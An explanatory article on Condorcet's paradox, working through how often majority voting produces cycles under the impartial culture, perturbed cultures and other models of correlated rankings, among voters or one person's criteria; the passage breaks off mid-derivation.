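# How often majority voting produces cycles when rankings are correlated, among voters and within one mind

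## What is a majority cycle, and what does it mean for rankings to be correlated?

A majority cycle is a loop in the results of majority voting, such as when most voters prefer option A to option B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. Whichever of the three the group picks, a majority would rather have another. This can happen even when every voter ranks the options consistently. The French mathematician and philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet described the problem in 1785, in an essay on the probability of majority decisions, and it is still known as Condorcet's paradox. It is one of the founding problems of social choice theory, which studies how individual preferences or judgments combine into collective ones.

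Three voters are enough to show that majority voting can produce a cycle. It is much harder to say how often cycles happen, because that depends on how the voters' rankings relate to one another. Rankings can be "correlated" in several quite different ways, which do not all have the same effect on cycles, although people often say simply that cycles become rare once rankings are correlated.

### Three voters and three options

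A ranking lists the options from best to worst. A strict ranking has no ties in it. Rankings are also transitive, meaning that anyone who puts A above B and B above C puts A above C as well. The full list of rankings, one for each voter, is a profile. Pairwise majority voting takes the options two at a time and asks which of the two more voters rank higher. The standard example of a cycle is this profile:

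| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Middle | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two to one. Voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so B beats C and C beats A by the same margin.

Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, points out that a cycle like this always involves three different majorities, and that no voter belongs to all three. Such a voter would have to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no transitive ranking allows. The majority is therefore a different group of people in each vote, not one group that keeps changing its mind. In the example, every voter is on the winning side in two of the three votes.

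A cycle can also let whoever sets the order of voting choose the winner. Suppose the group votes on two options and then compares the winner with the third. The option left out of the first vote always wins. If A meets C first, C wins and then loses to B. If A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C.

### No winner at the top, or a cycle somewhere

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a pairwise majority vote. The three-voter profile has none. In general, having no Condorcet winner is different from having a cycle, and the two occur with different frequencies.

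One of Miller's examples, relabelled, adds a fourth option, D, which all three voters rank second: ADBC, BDCA and CDAB. D beats each of the others by two to one, which makes it a Condorcet winner, although no voter ranks it first. A, B and C still form the same loop below it. A committee that needs only one option can take D, but if it needs a complete order, say because it is filling several posts in turn, majority voting still doesn't settle the order of A, B and C.

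Ties can leave no option that beats all the others, even when there is no cycle. If one voter ranks the options ABC and another ranks them BAC, A and B tie and both beat C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* counts an option as a Condorcet winner if it beats or ties with every rival, whereas Miller requires it to beat them all.

Theorists usually rule out ties by assuming an odd number of voters with strict rankings, as both Miller and *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020) do. Every pair of options then has a majority winner, so the absence of a Condorcet winner implies a cycle. Without a Condorcet winner, every option loses to another, so one can always move from an option to one that beats it. Because the number of options is finite, repeating this must eventually lead back to an option already visited, which completes a cycle.

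With exactly three options, a cycle also implies that there is no Condorcet winner. If one option beats both of the others, only one pair remains, and one pair cannot form a cycle. So when the number of voters is odd and rankings are strict, three options produce a cycle exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. With four or more options, cycles somewhere in the profile are at least as common as missing Condorcet winners, and the two frequencies can differ.

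### One person comparing three flats

Nothing in this arithmetic requires the voters to be separate people. Take someone choosing between three flats by price, size and location:

| | Monthly rent | Size | Journey to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | €900 | 50 m² | 20 minutes |
| Flat B | €1,000 | 80 m² | 35 minutes |
| Flat C | €1,100 | 65 m² | 10 minutes |

The person ranks the flats ABC by price, BCA by size and CAB by location, the same rankings as voters 1, 2 and 3. Price, size and location are criteria, the standards by which a person ranks options. If the person prefers whichever flat in a pair wins on more criteria, then A beats B (cheaper and closer), B beats C (cheaper and larger), and C beats A (larger and closer). These preferences form a cycle even though the person has not misjudged any of the flats.

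In economics, May (1954) argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* that we should expect circular preferences when people judge by numerous criteria. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, explain that the rule allows cycles because each criterion counts the same, however large or small the difference on it. Flat B gets one point for being 30 square metres larger than flat A, and flat A gets one point for being €100 cheaper. A person who instead gave each flat a single overall value and chose the highest could not have circular preferences, because numbers can always be put in order.

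Requiring a larger majority does not fully prevent cycles. Bar-Hillel and Margalit imagine someone who prefers one option to another only if it is better on at least eleven of twelve criteria. Twelve options are enough to produce a cycle under this rule. Suppose the first criterion ranks them 1 to 12, the second ranks them 2 to 12 and then 1, and the remaining criteria continue the rotation. Each option then beats its successor on eleven criteria, and option 12 beats option 1 on eleven as well. Under simple majority, the same rankings also contain shorter cycles, such as options 1, 5 and 9, where each beats the next on eight criteria and 9 beats 1 by the same margin. Feld and Grofman (1990) note in *Voting in One's Head as a Source of Nearly Transitive Individual Preferences* that, ties aside, any set of options that contains a cycle contains a cycle of exactly three.

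Feld and Grofman model the divided mind a little differently. Their chooser has several perspectives, each with its own ideal point, and prefers whichever option is closer to a majority of those points. Whether people really count criteria or perspectives this way is an empirical question, but if they do, everything that holds for voters also holds for them.

### Three meanings of "correlated"

Rankings may lean towards one common order, with most voters putting A near the top and C near the bottom but differing in the details. List (2002), in *Two Concepts of Agreement*, calls this agreement at a substantive level. In the extreme case, unanimity, cycles are impossible. Among the flats, the cheap one would also tend to be large and well placed.

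Rankings may also differ sharply and still share a structure. List calls this agreement at a meta-level, meaning that people agree on what the question is about but disagree about the answer. The usual illustration is a left-right line on which each voter has a favourite position and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. Such preferences are called single-peaked. *Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores* (Faliszewski, Sornat and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that nobody can put the extreme left-wing and extreme right-wing candidates in the top two places. With three options on the line, nobody can rank the middle one last. The three-voter cycle breaks that condition however one arranges the options, since each of A, B and C is somebody's last choice.

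For a profile to have this kind of structure, one line has to fit every ranking in the profile. Any single ranking trivially fits some line, as List observes, because one can lay the options out from best to worst.

Finally, some voters may copy others, so there are fewer independent voters than there seem to be. The *Social Choice Theory* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if all the members of a jury mimic a few opinion leaders, their verdict is no more reliable than that of a few independent people. That passage is about getting the facts right, but copying has a similar effect on cycles. If 99 voters copy the three in the example, 33 to each, the larger electorate has the same majority cycle as the original three.

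Copying can also destroy a cycle if it is lopsided enough. Suppose the person choosing a flat adds two more criteria, the deposit and the agent's fee, and both follow the rent. Three of the five criteria are now effectively the same, and together they outvote size and location on every pair. The result is the price order, ABC, which has no cycle but is no longer influenced by size or location.

### Kendall's tau, and why the average is not enough

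The usual measure of how far two rankings agree is a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. It takes every pair of options and checks whether the two rankings put the pair in the same order:

τ = (pairs ordered alike − pairs ordered oppositely) ÷ (all pairs)

Identical rankings have a tau of +1 and exactly reversed rankings have −1. Three options make three pairs, so the three-voter cycle is quick to work out:

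| Rankings compared | A and B | B and C | A and C | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC and BCA | opposite | alike | opposite | −1/3 |
| ABC and CAB | alike | opposite | opposite | −1/3 |
| BCA and CAB | opposite | opposite | alike | −1/3 |

The average correlation is −1/3, the lowest possible for three voters, because at least two of them must agree on any pair of options. This might suggest that a cycle is the same thing as very low correlation.

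The same average correlation can also occur without a cycle. Suppose the three flats lie along a railway line out of the city, with A in the centre, B halfway out and C at the end, and that rents fall and rooms get larger with distance. Price and size now both rank the flats CBA, while location ranks them ABC. Tau is +1 between price and size, and −1 between location and each of the others, so the average is again −1/3. But C beats both B and A, and B beats A, so the majority ranking is CBA. Two camps with exactly opposite rankings can never produce a cycle, whatever their sizes, because the larger camp wins every pairwise vote (and if the camps are equal, every vote is a tie).

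A large electorate with a cycle can even have a higher average tau than one without. If 99 voters are divided equally among the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, there is a cycle, and tau averaged over all pairs of voters is about +0.10, because each voter agrees completely with 32 others. With only one voter per ranking, the average is −1/3, though every pairwise vote has the same result. If 50 of the 99 voters instead rank the options CBA and 49 rank them ABC, there is no cycle, but the average tau is only about −0.01.

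Other averages have the same weakness. *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* (Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2023) examines a common agreement index, which is the gap between the shares of voters preferring each option in a pair, averaged over all pairs. The index is zero for two equal and opposite camps, which are polarised, and also for an electorate in which every possible ranking appears equally often, which is as diverse as an electorate can be. The paper's polarisation index distinguishes the two by comparing voters' distance from the best single ranking with their distance from the nearer of the best two. It is 1 for the opposed camps, because two rankings fit them perfectly, and 0.232 for the evenly spread electorate with eight candidates.

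The number of camps also matters, because when voters rank options, a majority cycle becomes possible only with three or more camps. *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections* (2026), which deals with ballots on which voters approve options instead of ranking them, defines polarisation as two groups that agree internally and strongly disagree with each other, but allows that the term might also cover three or more such groups.

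Average agreement still has some value as a guide, because when it is high enough the rankings are nearly identical, which leaves little room for a cycle. But List reports that when the social choice theorist William Gehrlein measured how close profiles come to unanimity, he found that closer profiles were more likely to avoid Condorcet's paradox, though the connection was much weaker than one might have hoped.

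## How often would cycles occur if rankings were random?

The standard model of voters who agree only by chance is the impartial culture, which provides a baseline for measuring how much agreement reduces cycles. A culture is the probability distribution from which each voter independently draws a ranking, and in the impartial culture every possible ranking is equally likely. With three options, each voter has a one-in-six chance of drawing each of the rankings ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. No option is ranked higher than another on average, and knowing one voter's ranking doesn't help you guess anyone else's.

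### Counting the smallest case

Three such voters can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely profiles, so the chance of a cycle is the number of profiles that produce one, divided by 216. In one possible cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each of these three results needs at least two supporters, so the cycle needs at least six supporting votes. A voter with a consistent ranking can support at most two of the three results, so three voters supply at most six votes. Every voter must therefore support exactly two results, and exactly one voter must oppose each result.

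The ranking ABC opposes only "C beats A", BCA opposes only "A beats B", and CAB opposes only "B beats C". The three voters must therefore each hold a different one of these rankings, and there are six ways to assign them. The loop in the opposite direction arises in six more ways, from ACB, CBA and BAC. That makes 12 cyclic profiles out of 216, which is 1 in 18, or about 5.6%. Someone who compared three flats on three unrelated criteria, counting each criterion equally, would get a cycle in about one in eighteen such choices.

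### Very many voters

Cycles become slightly more likely as the number of voters grows. According to figures collected in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, the chance is 6.9% with five voters, 7.5% with seven and 8.2% with fifteen. It levels off at 8.8%, a limit that the French mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud first calculated in 1952.

We can derive the limit from the three steps of the loop: A over B, B over C, and C over A. At each step, a voter scores +1 for agreeing and −1 for disagreeing. Adding up all the voters' scores gives a margin for each step. There is a cycle if all three margins are positive or all three are negative, and in the negative case the loop runs backwards.

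The three margins are not independent, because each voter's ranking is transitive. The product of a voter's scores on the first two steps is +1 for ABC, which agrees with both steps, and for CBA, which agrees with neither. It is −1 for the other four rankings. The average product is (2 − 4) ÷ 6 = −1/3, and since each score has a mean of zero and a variance of one, this is also their correlation. The other two pairs of steps have the same correlation. This means that only one in three voters who prefer A to B also prefers B to C.

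Each margin is a sum of many independent votes. By the central limit theorem, the three margins together therefore approach a normal distribution, with the same correlations of −1/3. For three normal variables with mean zero and correlations r₁, r₂ and r₃, there is an exact formula for the chance that all are positive:

P(all positive) = 1/8 + (arcsin r₁ + arcsin r₂ + arcsin r₃) ÷ 4π

When all three correlations are −1/3, this comes to 0.125 − 0.081 = 0.044. A cycle can run in either direction, so its probability is twice that, or 0.088.

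If the margins had been independent, the formula would have given 1/8, and the chance of a cycle would have been 1/4, which matches the two in eight possible combinations of pairwise results that are cycles. The negative correlation alone lowers the chance from 25% to 8.8%, so the consistency of individual voters partly carries over to the group. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* extends the point to any number of options by showing that, among sets of margins of the same overall size, the more cyclic ones are less likely.

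The limit is a good approximation even for fairly small groups. In *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025) derived a correction to it. The correction shrinks with the square root of the number of voters and otherwise depends only on whether that number is odd or even, since even numbers allow ties. For the odd numbers above, the gap from the limit shrinks faster than that, from 3.2 percentage points with three voters to 0.6 with fifteen.

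### Another meaning of "random"

*Exploiting Polyhedral Symmetries in Social Choice* (Schürmann, 2011) uses another model that treats all rankings evenly, the impartial anonymous culture. In this model, only the number of voters holding each ranking matters, not who they are, and every set of counts is equally likely. With three voters and three options, two of the 56 possible sets of counts produce a cycle, so the chance of a cycle is 3.6%, compared with 5.6% under the impartial culture.

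The figure is lower because this model gives more weight to agreement. Unanimity for ABC is one of the 216 profiles and one of the 56 sets of counts, so its probability rises from 1/216 to 1/56. The cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A covers six profiles but only one set of counts, so its probability falls from 6/216 to 1/56. As the number of voters grows, the chance that a given option is the Condorcet winner tends to 5/16. The chance that any of the three options wins therefore tends to 15/16, and the chance of a cycle tends to 1/16, or 6.25%.

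This model is equivalent to picking the population's shares of the six rankings at random, with every combination of shares equally likely, and then drawing the voters from that population. The voters are therefore not independent, so despite its name the model is not a culture in the sense defined above. Most populations picked this way lean in some direction, and even a random lean lowers the chance of a cycle in large electorates from 8.8% to 6.25%.

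### More options

The number of options matters more than the number of voters. This table gives the probability that a Condorcet winner exists under the impartial culture, using figures from *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*. A dash means the paper lists no figure for that case.

| Voters | 3 options | 4 options | 5 options | 8 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
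| 3 | 0.944 | 0.889 | 0.840 | 0.729 | – |
| 5 | 0.931 | 0.861 | 0.800 | 0.666 | – |
| 7 | 0.925 | 0.850 | 0.785 | 0.641 | – |
| Very many | 0.912 | 0.825 | 0.749 | 0.585 | 0.511 |

The probability that one option beats each of the others by majority vote falls by about three percentage points when very many voters, rather than three, rank three options. It falls by more than twenty points when three voters rank eight options rather than three.

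For any odd number of voters, going from three options to four exactly doubles the chance that there is no winner. With three voters it rises from 5.6% to 11.1%, and with very many voters from 8.8% to 17.5%. The figure for four options can be worked out from the figure for three because reversing every ranking turns an option that beats all the others into one that loses to all of them, and under the impartial culture the reversed profile is just as likely as the original.

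The table understates how common cycles are because it leaves out cycles among options that all lose to a Condorcet winner. Ten options contain 120 trios. With three voters, each trio has a 1 in 18 chance of being cyclic, so a profile contains about 6.7 cyclic trios on average. Cyclic trios tend to occur together, so the average alone does not determine the chance that a profile has none.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that with three or more voters, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as options are added. A rough version of the argument needs only the 1 in 18 chance that three voters produce a cycle among three options. Thirty options can be split into ten separate trios. Under the impartial culture, a voter's orderings of these trios are independent, so the chance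 that none of the ten is cyclic is 17/18 to the tenth power, or 56%. Each further separate trio multiplies this chance by 17/18. Thirty options contain 4,060 trios in all, so the true chance of avoiding every cycle is lower still.

### A few criteria and a long list

Most of this research concerns elections, which have many voters and few candidates. When someone compares a long list of flats on a handful of criteria, the criteria act as the voters and the flats as the candidates, so there are few voters and many candidates. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, studied this case, using the example of a group of friends trying to agree on a holiday rental.

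The economists Mark Garman and Morton Kamien had conjectured in 1968 that, for a fixed number of voters, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls to zero as the list grows. Robert May, who is not the May of the 1954 paper on circular preferences, proved this in 1971 and found the rate for three voters. The rate for larger groups stayed open for about fifty years, until Sauermann showed that with 2k − 1 voters and a large number n of options

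P(Condorcet winner) ≈ C × n^(−(k−1)/k)

where C depends only on the number of voters. Three voters means k = 2, so the chance falls as one over the square root of n, and a list four times as long halves it. With five voters the exponent is −2/3 and with seven it is −3/4, so extra criteria make the decline steeper. For three voters C is about 2.78. That puts the chance of a winner at roughly a quarter with 100 options and below 3% with 10,000. The formula holds only for long lists: with eight options it would give 98%, when the true figure is 73%.

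The proof also shows why cycles become more likely as options are added. Let each voter give every option a random number between 0 and 1, and rank the options from the lowest number to the highest. This reproduces the impartial culture exactly, and an option's number is roughly the share of options ranked above it. Suppose an option does very well and gets 0.1 from all three voters. A rival beats it if at least two voters rank the rival higher, which has a probability of 2.8%. The option therefore stays unbeaten 82% of the time against seven rivals, but 6% of the time against 99.

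An option has a reasonable chance of beating all n rivals only if its probability of losing to any one of them is at most about 1/n. With three voters, this generally requires a place in about the top 1/√n of every ranking, such as the top ten of a hundred options or the top hundred of ten thousand. The chance that a given option places that high in all three rankings is (1/√n)³. Multiplying by the number of options, n, gives 1/√n, the rate in the formula. A longer list is therefore less likely to contain such an option, even though it has more contenders.

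Berchenko and Liu showed in *On the Cardinality of the Smith Set Under Impartial Culture* (October 2026) that a long list of options without a Condorcet winner almost never has a small group of leading options. This leading group is called the top cycle, or Smith set, and is the smallest group in which every member beats every option outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, the group consists of that option alone. Otherwise it has at least three members, and a single majority cycle runs through all of them.

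For any fixed odd number of voters from three upwards, the probability that the top cycle contains every option tends to 1 as the number of options grows. Colin Bell proved in 1981 that the top cycle also tends to contain every option when the electorate is very large. Top cycles of a few options are much rarer than single winners. With three voters and n options, the probability that the top cycle has exactly three members falls as n^(−3/2), while the probability of a single winner falls as n^(−1/2). Berchenko and Liu were interested in small top cycles partly because developers use fixed panels of people to compare large numbers of AI outputs.

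For a person who decides by counting criteria, this result is worse than having no winner. If the top cycle contains every option, the person can get from any option to any other through a series of swaps, each of which is an improvement on most criteria. Someone who kept exchanging one flat for a "better" one could end up with a flat that was worse than the first on every criterion.

The chance of a Condorcet winner can fall as options are added even when some rankings are likelier than others. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* also covers the Luce model, in which each option has a weight and a voter builds a ranking by drawing options one at a time, with probabilities proportional to the weights of those that remain. If the weights stay between two fixed positive bounds, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls at the same rate as in Sauermann's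 formula, apart from logarithmic factors. A moderately favoured option does not prevent this decline, because its advantage stays the same while the number of rivals grows.

A large electorate does not make a Condorcet winner likely when there are many options. In *On Likelihood of a Condorcet Winner*, Pittel (2025) let the numbers of voters and options grow together under the impartial culture, with far more voters than options. Once the electorate is large enough, the chance of a winner is at most about 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of options.

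### What the model is for

Nobody claims that the impartial culture describes real voters. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* calls it a strong and often unrealistic assumption, but a natural place to start. Sauermann points out that someone who likes the beach will tend to rank all the beach rentals highly, and that some rentals are better than others. This would explain why groups of friends can usually agree on a holiday rental, although only data can show how real rankings of long lists behave. If the model applied to one person's criteria, knowing a flat's rent wouldn't help at all in guessing its size.

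The model provides a point of comparison by isolating the cycles that come from majority voting itself, without any pattern in what people want. Garman and Kamien proposed using it to classify other cultures. They called a culture "similar" if a large electorate drawn from it is more likely to have a Condorcet winner than one drawn from the impartial culture, and "antagonistic" if it is less likely.

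Antagonistic cultures exist, so cycles among three options can occur more than 8.8% of the time. Suppose each voter is equally likely to draw ABC, BCA or CAB. Three voters then form a cycle whenever they draw three different rankings, which happens in 6 cases out of 27, or 22% of the time. That is four times the rate under the impartial culture. Sauermann proved that rotating a single order like this gives the lowest possible chance of a Condorcet winner, for any number of options and any odd number of voters. With three voters and 100 options, the chance of a Condorcet winner is 3%. This proof refuted William Gehrlein's claim that the impartial culture was the worst case, though for three options the impartial culture is the worst among cultures without a built-in majority cycle.

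For large electorates, the model's least realistic feature is how evenly it divides voters. The typical margin between two options is about the square root of the number of voters. With a million voters, that is around a thousand votes, or a tenth of a percentage point, and every pair of options is typically that close. The 8.8% figure depends on these near-ties, and even a slight preference that most voters share can outweigh such small margins.

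## How much agreement does it take to remove cycles?

In a very large electorate, almost any shared lean, even a slight one, removes majority cycles. A group of three needs far more agreement. If each member adopts a common ranking half the time and otherwise ranks at random, the chance of a cycle only halves. Random differences don't average out over three voters as they do over a million, so theorems about large electorates are a poor guide to a small committee, or to a person comparing flats on three criteria.

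### The worst case for a large electorate

Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003), in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, asked which culture produces the most cycles as the electorate grows without limit. They left out cultures with a built-in cycle, meaning those whose majority results form a loop when their probabilities are treated as shares of a population. A large enough sample from such a culture will almost certainly reproduce the loop, so finding a cycle there tells us nothing new. They also left out some borderline cases involving ties, by requiring that if A at least ties with B and B at least ties with C, then A at least ties with C.

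For three options, they proved that the probability of a cycle goes to zero as the sample grows unless the culture ties every pair exactly. Suppose the culture favours A over B. Their condition then rules out B at least tying with C while C at least ties with A, so the culture must also favour either A over C or C over B. If it favours A over C, the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A requires C to beat A, and the reverse cycle requires B to beat A. Either way, the sample has to reverse a majority preference in the population, and the probability of that goes to zero as the sample grows. The same argument applies if the culture favours C over B.

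They also proved that, among cultures that tie every pair, the impartial culture produces the most cycles. This part of the proof uses the margins on the three steps of the loop, with each voter again scoring +1 or −1 on each step. A voter with a strict ranking agrees with two steps and opposes one, or the reverse. If you multiply the scores two at a time, the three products are therefore always +1, −1 and −1 in some order, and they add up to −1. It follows that the three correlations between the margins also add up to −1 in every such culture. Cultures differ only in how they divide that total:

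P(cycle) = 1/4 + (arcsin r₁ + arcsin r₂ + arcsin r₃) ÷ 2π

The formula gives its largest value, the familiar limit of 8.8%, when all three correlations are −1/3. With strict rankings, only the impartial culture produces these correlations. If half the population ranks the options ABC and half ranks them CBA, the correlations are +1, −1 and −1, and the formula gives zero.

The theorem also covers voters who are indifferent between some options. In 1995 the political scientist Bradford Jones and three colleagues simulated elections in which voters' rankings could contain ties. With three candidates and just over a million voters, the chance of a cycle fell to 5.6%, and they argued that this more realistic model fitted the rarity of observed cycles. Tsetlin and colleagues replied that any departure from the impartial culture, realistic or not, lowers the chance of a cycle unless it builds one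 in. A lower chance is therefore not evidence that a model describes voters well.

Gehrlein and Lepelley (2010), in *The Value of Research Based on Simple Assumptions about Voters' Preferences*, defend balanced models on similar grounds. They accept that these models overestimate how often cycles occur, because the margins between options are so small. The estimates are still useful as upper bounds, since a paradox that is rare under these assumptions should be even rarer in practice. For cycles, though, the bound holds only if the electorate is large and the population has no cycle of its own.

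### Four or more options

Tsetlin and colleagues conjectured that the impartial culture is also the worst case for any larger number of options, but they thought a rigorous proof looked intractable and gave several informal arguments instead. Four options make six pairs, so there are 64 possible patterns of majority results, of which only 24 are consistent rankings. The other 40 can all remain possible in the limit only if the culture ties every pair. They also expected the overall chance of a cycle to peak when the chance for each trio of options peaks, as it does under the impartial culture. Since relabelling the options doesn't change the problem, they expected the worst culture to treat all options alike. Among cultures of strict rankings, only the impartial culture stays the same under every relabelling.

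None of this is a proof. Trios overlap, so a culture that is worst for each trio separately need not be worst for all of them together. A symmetric problem can also have an asymmetric solution. For example, the culture that produces a Condorcet winner least often for groups of a fixed size consists of rotations of a single order, which favours each option over the next.

Sauermann still described the claim as a conjecture in 2022. Xia (2020) had offered what he called an asymptotic answer in *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice*, showing that the chance of a cycle under the impartial culture stays above some positive constant as the electorate grows. No other culture can exceed that chance by more than a constant factor, because no probability exceeds 1. But another culture could still produce cycles somewhat more often, so the exact maximum remains open.

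### Which way the lean points

In *Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles*, List (2001) called the impartial culture "a rather unstable limiting case". He showed that, with three options, a slight systematic deviation from it typically makes the probability of a cycle approach 0 as voters are added, but makes it approach 1 if the deviation is itself cyclic.

The cases in the table start from the impartial culture, with a small amount of probability moved between rankings. The first two rows illustrate List's results, and the third is a borderline case that his propositions do not cover.

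| Small change to the impartial culture | Effect on the population's majorities | Chance of a cycle with very many voters |
|---|---|---|
| Move some probability from CAB to ABC | A and B both beat C, and tie with each other | 0% |
| Move equal amounts from CBA, ACB and BAC to ABC, BCA and CAB | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | 100% |
| Move some probability from BAC to ABC | A beats B, and C ties with both | about 20% |

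In the third row, A is practically certain to beat B in a large sample, so a cycle occurs whenever C loses to B and beats A. The margins for those two results have a correlation of about −1/3, so the chance is 1/4 + arcsin(−1/3) ÷ 2π, or 19.6%. A little agreement about a single pair has more than doubled the risk. This doesn't contradict the worst-case theorem, because the theorem's condition on ties excludes such a culture. The result is also fragile. As the sample grows, a slight lean in one of C's contests would move the chance to 0 or one half, depending on its direction, and leans in both would move it to 0 or 1.

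List regarded which kind of lean is more common as an empirical question. He thought the harmless kind more plausible, because its mathematical conditions are less demanding and because observed cycles seem to be rare. One way to quantify the first reason is to pick a culture for three options at random, with every combination of probabilities equally likely, although real populations are not picked this way. The chance that the culture has a built-in cycle is 1/16, which is also the limit of the cycle probability under the impartial anonymous culture as the electorate grows.

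A lean can remove cycles even when voters draw their rankings from different cultures. Xia let an adversary choose each voter's culture from a permitted set, where every culture gives every ranking at least some minimum probability. The voters then draw their rankings independently. He proved that, for a fixed number of options, the adversary's best chance of producing a cycle either shrinks exponentially as voters are added or does not approach zero. It shrinks exponentially if no mixture of the permitted cultures contains a cycle, even when a tie may count as a step in either direction.

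For agreement to remove cycles, the voters' leans must not cancel out. If a third of the voters lean towards ABC, a third towards BCA and a third towards CAB, the majority preferences form a cycle, even if each voter's preferences are strong and stable.

### Three voters and a shared ranking

The perturbed culture is the simplest model of voters who lean toward the same ranking. Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, traces it to a 1967 paper by Oliver Williamson and Thomas Sargent, who used it to ask whether Condorcet's paradox matters in practice. Each voter independently adopts one shared ranking with probability θ and otherwise draws a ranking uniformly at random. At θ = 0 this is the impartial culture, and at θ = 1 everyone agrees. For any θ above zero, the chance that there is no Condorcet winner goes to zero as the number of voters grows.

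With three voters, it is easy to work out the chance of a cycle. If two or three of them adopt the shared ranking, they form a majority on every pair, and there is no cycle. If none of them does, all three rankings are random and the chance is 1/18. If exactly one does, the chance is also 1/18. Two random voters complete a cycle with ABC only if one draws BCA and the other CAB, which happens in 2 of 36 cases, and the same is true of any other fixed ranking. So the chance of a cycle is 1/18 multiplied by the chance that at most one voter adopts the shared ranking:

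P(cycle) = [(1 − θ)³ + 3θ(1 − θ)²] ÷ 18 = (1 − θ)²(1 + 2θ) ÷ 18

This explains why a weak lean has so little effect in a small group. If only one voter adopts the shared ranking, the chance of a cycle stays the same, because the other two still rank at random. It falls only if a second voter adopts the ranking too, which is unlikely when θ is small. The formula expands to (1 − 3θ² + 2θ³) ÷ 18, which has no term in θ alone. A θ of 0.1 lowers the chance of a cycle only from 5.6% to 5.4%.

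The lean also determines the average rank correlation. With probability θ², two voters both adopt the shared ranking and have a tau of 1. Otherwise at least one of their rankings is random, so the expected tau is zero. The expected tau between two voters is therefore θ². The next table gives the chance of a cycle among three options. The figures for five and seven voters come from the same kind of counting.

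| θ | Expected tau | 3 voters | 5 voters | 7 voters | Very many voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.6% | 6.9% | 7.5% | 8.8% |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 4.7% | 5.9% | 6.2% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.8% | 3.0% | 2.7% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0% |

When θ is 0.25, a cycle is more likely with seven voters than with three, although the chance eventually falls to zero as the number of voters grows. Adding voters raises the risk from random rankings, as it does under the impartial culture, but it also strengthens the effect of the shared lean, which reduces the risk. When the lean is weak and there are few voters, the first effect is larger.

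With three voters, the factor (1 − θ)²(1 + 2θ) applies to lists of any length, because two voters with the same ranking settle every pair, and a single voter who adopts the shared ranking doesn't change the odds. At θ = 0.5, the factor halves the chance that there is no Condorcet winner, from 27% to about 14% with eight options. With 100 options and the same θ, more than a third of profiles would still have no winner. The same level of agreement may therefore leave little risk of a cycle among three flats but a considerable risk on a long list.

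### How many voters a lean needs

A lean toward a shared ranking reliably decides majority votes once the expected margin is large compared with the variation due to chance. In the perturbed culture, each voter adds θ on average to the margin by which a higher option in that ranking beats a lower one. With n voters, the expected margin is θn and the chance variation is about √n. Their ratio is θ√n, so the lean dominates only when n is well above 1/θ², which is 100 if θ is 0.1 and 10,000 if θ is 0.01.

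For three options, a small θ and many voters, a normal approximation puts the chance of a cycle at about 7% when θ√n is 1, about 2% when it is 2, and about 0.1% when it is 3. With 10,000 voters, a θ of 0.01 therefore barely reduces the chance of a cycle, but a θ of 0.03 almost eliminates it.

Tsetlin and colleagues give a figure that fits this scaling. Suppose the margin on every pair is at least 10% of the electorate, as in a 55–45 split. Then 951 voters are enough to limit the chance of error on each pair to about one in a thousand. With three options there are three pairs, so the chance of avoiding a cycle is at least 99.7%. With ten options there are 45 pairs, so the chance is at least 95.5%. In the perturbed culture a 10% margin means θ = 0.1, so 951 is roughly ten times 1/θ².

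Cycles disappear in a large enough electorate, however small θ is. Preventing manipulation, in which a group of voters gets a result they prefer by misreporting their rankings, can require a minimum θ. Durand found that under plurality voting with four candidates and a very large electorate, a group that can do this almost always exists if θ is below 0.2 and almost never does if θ is above 0.2. A θ of 0.1 would therefore remove the cycles from that electorate but leave opportunities for manipulation.

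Someone who compares options on three criteria can't rely on large numbers to prevent cycles, and can't realistically add thousands more criteria. Avoiding cycles would require the criteria to agree strongly or to disagree in a pattern that rules cycles out.

### How bad a small group can be

Tsetlin and colleagues point out that the worst-case theorem holds only in the limit of large samples, so it fails for small groups. They add that for any fixed sample size, some culture produces cycles with a probability arbitrarily close to one half. Their example gives ABC a probability just above one half and divides the rest equally between BCA and CAB. About three quarters of the population then prefer A to B, and about three quarters prefer B to C, but A leads C only slightly. In a fairly large sample, A almost certainly beats B and B almost certainly beats C, but C has nearly an even chance of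 beating A and completing a cycle. A much larger sample would reveal A's lead over C, and the cycles would disappear.

The example produces cycles much less often in very small samples than in large ones. Three voters from this culture produce a cycle only if they draw three different rankings, which happens with probability close to 6 × 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 3/16, or 19%. The chance of a cycle rises to about 40% with nine voters and about 49% with 25.

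No other culture can bring three voters close to one half either. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities of ABC, BCA and CAB, and q₁, q₂ and q₃ those of ACB, CBA and BAC. The chance that three independent voters form a cycle is

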